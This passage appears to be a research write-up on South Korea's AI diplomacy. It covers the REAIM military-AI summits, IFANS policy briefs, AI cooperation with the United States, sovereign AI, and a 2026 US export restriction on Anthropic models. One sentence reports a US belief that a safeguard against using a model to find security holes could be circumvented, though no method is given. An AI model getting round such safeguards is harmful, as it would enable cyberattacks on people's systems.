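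The same press release announced a regional meeting in Seoul on 20 and 21 May 2025, which South Korea hosted with Spain and the Netherlands. About 40 officials from the foreign and defence ministries of 12 countries compared their national policies. Cho Koo-rae, the vice minister for strategy and intelligence, told them that norms should rest on a "comprehensive and balanced perspective". MOFA had taken much the same position at the summit.

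South Korea continued this work after the change of president in June 2025. It held the rotating presidency of the UN Security Council that September, and President Lee Jae Myung chaired a debate on AI and international security.

MOFA had expected the third REAIM summit to meet in A Coruña, Spain, in the same month, but it took place on 4 and 5 February 2026. By then there was a parallel process at the UN General Assembly, which Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (2026) describes as more formal and more inclusive of states, with a first informal meeting due in Geneva in June 2026. REAIM's advantage is that companies and researchers take part directly.

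In *Pathways to Action*, the outcome document from A Coruña, REAIM (2026) stressed capacity-building, including help for countries drafting policies and guidelines, and declared that "the time has come to take steps towards operationalization" of the principles from The Hague and Seoul. Cho had set the same task seventeen months earlier, in September 2024, when he said the focus would now be on "translating principles into concrete actions".

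### Whether the brief had any influence

IFANS has published only the heading of the section that would contain the brief's recommendations, if there are any, so it is impossible to say which ones the government adopted.

The brief discusses a summit South Korea had already co-hosted and another it had already planned, so it cannot have prompted the policy as a whole, though it could have affected the details. If it appeared in August 2024, diplomats could have read it before they finished the Blueprint. If it appeared in October, it could only have influenced the UN resolution and what came later.

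South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had other advisers too. Its meeting on 3 June 2024 to prepare for the summit included the defence ministry and the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, a military research institute. Even if the brief's full text turned out to match the Blueprint closely, the ideas could have come from any of these bodies or from the Dutch.

Song's column raises a similar problem. Her emphasis on capacity-building reappears in the A Coruña document, but she took the subject from the Blueprint, which governments had already adopted.

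## AI cooperation with the United States

An IFANS brief from about the middle of 2025 covers AI in South Korea's alliance with the United States. IFANS shows the brief's four headings, but no title, author, date or series. The brief has an introduction, a section called "AI Policy in the Second Trump Administration", a section on South Korea's AI policy and the state of cooperation between the two countries, and a final section called "AI Collaboration in ROK-US Alliance and International Coordination Strategy" (ROK is the Republic of Korea). The institute has six known texts on AI, including this one, if the brief on Biden's policy is its own.

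The AI brief probably came out in the summer of 2025. In the institute's Korean-language listing, it is above a brief on the foreign policy of the new South Korean government, which took office on 4 June. The newest entries are probably at the top, because the English version of a brief on the Shangri-La Dialogue, a defence conference held in Singapore from 30 May to 1 June, is well above the Korean one. Another nearby entry reviews Trump's first hundred days back in office, which ended in late April. But the institute's English versions can follow the Korean by a week or two, so the author may have written the original before the election.

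Any recommendations are presumably in the last section, but its heading does not show what they are. The foreign ministry's own statements from the same months are more informative.

### The AI Diplomacy Division and the talk at KAIST

The two governments had done little together on AI by then. The Korea Economic Institute's *Canvasing Variations in US-South Korea Cooperation on AI and Quantum Technology* describes national-level cooperation as "relatively limited and delayed", although some companies had worked together because their industries needed it. At Camp David in 2023, the leaders of the United States, South Korea and Japan called AI "a transformative technology" and agreed to promote international governance of it. A bilateral working group first met shortly before the AI Seoul Summit. According to BABL AI's *South Korea and U.S. Establish Bilateral AI Working Group*, its members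 promised to collaborate on international standards, joint research and compatible AI policies.

South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs opened its AI Diplomacy Division as a temporary unit in February 2025, describing AI as a potential "game changer" in international relations. The division was to build partnerships with individual countries, take part in talks at bodies such as the UN, the G7 and the OECD, and work with other South Korean agencies. The ministry named only the United States as a partner country, and did not explain in its announcement what South Korea wanted from the United States.

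On 14 May, the diplomat Shin Dongmin addressed that question at KAIST, a South Korean research university. KAIST's *The Second Trump Administration's Shifts in AI Strategy* (2025) introduces him as director of the ministry's "Office of International AI Diplomacy", presumably another English name for the new division. Shin had a doctorate in war studies and had worked on Korean Peninsula peace negotiations and preparations for a UN plastics treaty.

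Shin compared how the United States, China and Europe were promoting innovation and controlling supply chains. For South Korea, he set out three priorities:

- building national capacity in data, computing and the use of AI
- strengthening cooperation with the United States, and with the United States and Japan together
- "exploring strategies for Sovereign AI"

Sovereign AI means models and computing capacity that a country controls itself. The word "exploring" suggests that the ministry had not yet settled its policy on sovereign AI, though the wording is KAIST's and may not be Shin's.

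| Subject | Ministry announcement, February 2025 | Shin's talk, May 2025 | IFANS brief's headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with the United States | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three-way work with Japan | No | Yes | No |
| Sovereign AI | No | Yes | No |
| AI and chip supply chains | No | Yes | No |
| Wider international work | Yes | Yes | Yes, as "international coordination" |

The brief may well discuss Japan or sovereign AI under one of its broad headings. The table does show that the ministry's own account became more specific between February and May. The different occasions could explain some of this, because a press release about a new office has less room for strategy than a university talk.

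American policy was also changing quickly. In the week of Shin's talk, the Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that would have limited exports of advanced AI chips country by country. Diplomats could also get research on American AI policy from the ministry's Center for Economic Security and Foreign Affairs. For the centre, Choi, An and Lee (2025) covered the withdrawal in *경제안보 Review* (Economic Security Review) on 23 May. In the 29 August issue, Kim, An and Im (2025) surveyed how the major countries were reorganising their AI policies, which overlaps with the subject of the IFANS brief.

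### From Yoon to Lee

Sovereign AI was on the ministry's agenda before Lee Jae Myung took office. President Yoon declared martial law in December 2024, the National Assembly impeached him within two weeks, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. Acting presidents were running the government when the ministry opened its AI division and when Shin spoke at KAIST, both before Lee won the election on 3 June.

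Lee's government made it a much larger project. In September 2025, it launched a presidential council on AI strategy, which drafted a national plan over three months and more than 100 meetings. The plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026) (Republic of Korea AI Action Plan), covers 2026 to 2028 and aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. Its twelve areas include computing infrastructure, next-generation technology, talent, AI models and defence, and the last is diplomacy, listed as a "global AI initiative".

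Security was less prominent in Lee's programme. CSIS's *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges* found that his pledges emphasised innovation. It also reported that the country's AI Safety Research Institute had only 14 staff for safety evaluation, policy research, technology development, standards and international cooperation. Regardless of the alliance's strategy, an institute of that size would struggle to contribute much to work with American evaluators.

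Lee promised "pragmatic diplomacy". In *‘모범동맹’의 딜레마 혹은 망상* (The Dilemma or Delusion of the "Model Ally"), Lee Hye-jeong, a political scientist at Chung-Ang University, describes this as a correction of Yoon's "values diplomacy", under which Seoul had aligned itself fully with Washington. The new government wanted more autonomy and a full restoration of relations with China. But it also kept previous governments' goal of a comprehensive alliance covering security, the economy and technology, and it accepted an American demand to raise defence spending to 3.5% of GDP. Lee Hye-jeong doubts that these aims are compatible.

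The chancellor of KNDA, Kim Heung-kyu, gave a milder account of pragmatic diplomacy at the academy's forum in September 2026. According to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he said it focused on peace, cooperation and shared prosperity, and that South Korea had benefited from an open and stable international order. The ministry's summary of his remarks does not mention AI. Cho Hyun, Lee's foreign minister, said at the forum that the policy rested on "alliance, self-reliance, and solidarity".

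Those three words could also summarize Shin's talk, which covered cooperation with Washington, sovereign AI and work in international bodies. So the change of president seems to have altered the scale of the AI effort more than its direction.

### What has happened since the brief

The section on Trump's AI policy may have gone out of date within weeks, because the United States published an AI Action Plan in July 2025. Trade then became a larger part of the relationship. Lee Chung Min recalls in *Beyond Shocks* that after the new South Korean government took office, Washington announced steep tariffs and demanded hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. Trump and Lee Jae Myung approved a trade and investment deal on 29 October, which the two governments reaffirmed in a Joint Fact Sheet. In *How the U.S.-South Korea Joint Fact Sheet Lays the Future*, Rozman (2026) counts cybersecurity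 and defence industry cooperation among the alliance's "new frontiers".

The most serious test of the partnership came in June 2026, when the American AI company Anthropic cut off foreign access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under a US export control measure (The Korea Times, *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*, 2026). Mythos 5 finds weaknesses in software at an expert level, and Fable 5 is a version with more safeguards for general use. Anthropic said the US government believed there was a way around a safeguard against using the model to find security holes. Despite the alliance, South Korea's government and companies lost access along with everyone else abroad.

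Im (2026) acknowledges in *What are the minimum requirements for sovereign AI?* that the restrictions were "relatively short". But they showed that Washington could control a model as well as a chip. The Korea Economic Institute (2026) explains that this unsettles the usual export controls, which assume that something physical crosses a border. A foreign customer can use a powerful model without receiving any hardware, and the supplier can withdraw access just as easily.

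South Korean officials took the episode as a reason to speed up work on their own technology. Korea Economic Daily's *South Korea Recasts Strategic Technology Priorities* reports that the government said technology sovereignty had become more important and sorted 513 technologies into a new list of 55 strategic ones. Key projects in those 55 would get priority for research funds. In August, Ha Jung-woo, the new standing vice chairman of the presidential council, warned that controls on the best models could return at any time. He also wanted a review of the project to build a national foundation model, a large general-purpose model, to see whether it could narrow the gap with the leading ones, according to The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026).

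How much sovereignty South Korea needs is still an open question. Im asks for control over core areas such as defence and finance, so that a foreign shutdown during a crisis would not paralyse the state. A domestic model could provide that control without matching the best American ones. Ha's test is harder to pass because the leading models keep improving. *Policy Research for Securing Sustainable Sovereign AI*, by Ahn, Jung and Jin, is closer to Im's position. It defines technological sovereignty as the ability to develop and procure essential technologies independently, so that a country can manage and reduce one-sided dependence. This definition doesn't require a country to make everything itself.

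Complete independence from American technology would be difficult. South Korea is funding domestic AI chips, including a project worth about $664 million that aims to develop ten on-device chips by 2030. But the US government's International Trade Administration sees the project as an opening for American suppliers of chip-design software and licensed designs. A chip developed in South Korea with those products could still be subject to American controls.

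The United States also depends on South Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix make roughly 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, a component of advanced AI chips, according to Chanlett-Avery and Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute. In July 2026, a month after the cut-off, Lee Jae Myung hosted an AI summit in San Francisco with the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. South Korea announced $950 billion in AI initiatives there, more than half of it from a deal between Nvidia and SK Hynix for data centres and memory. Seoul thus responded to losing access to American models by building its own and tying its companies more closely to the American industry. If the United States needs South Korean memory, it has a reason to hesitate before cutting South Korea off again.

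CSIS's *AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance* argues for extending the military alliance to technology. It says that AI must eventually run in robots, factories and unmanned weapons, and that the United States is weak at this physical stage, while China has the world's largest manufacturing base. South Korea's industry could help fill that gap. Chanlett-Avery and Lee are less sure that the two governments will cooperate as readily as companies. They think Trump's transactional approach to allies could hold back cooperation on sensitive military technology, and ask whether commercial partnerships can make up for this.

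### IFANS briefs before and after June 2025

The institute's Korean brief on the new government's foreign policy has no heading on AI or technology. IFANS also lists an English text, which may be a shorter version or a separate paper. It has only two sections, on the government's orientation and on policy recommendations, and neither heading mentions AI.

Two other briefs from about mid-2025 deal with technology as part of trade. One covers US-China competition for "technological hegemony" and the outlook for Trump's technology trade policy, and ends with "Impacts and Response Measures". The other examines economic security in American trade talks. Its last heading mentions negotiations with the United States in Korean, but only "Trade Negotiations" in English. This brief probably predates the October deal, since that heading refers to future talks.

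The only later IFANS paper on AI with a firm date, on CES and Davos, appeared in March 2026, three months before the United States restricted Anthropic's models. No IFANS brief on AI, chips or technology competition has been found from the rest of 2026, even though the restrictions and the San Francisco summit both directly concerned the alliance.

Under Yoon, the institute's AI briefs were about disinformation and responsible military use. Since Lee took office, the G7 brief has discussed AI alongside critical minerals and energy, and the brief on CES and Davos has discussed it alongside economic security. That looks like a move from rules to industry and supply, but the sample is tiny and Lee may not be the cause. Trump had returned to the White House more than four months before Lee's election, and Shin was already discussing chip supply chains and sovereign AI in May. The institute's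 researchers had good reason to follow the change in US policy whoever won the South Korean election.
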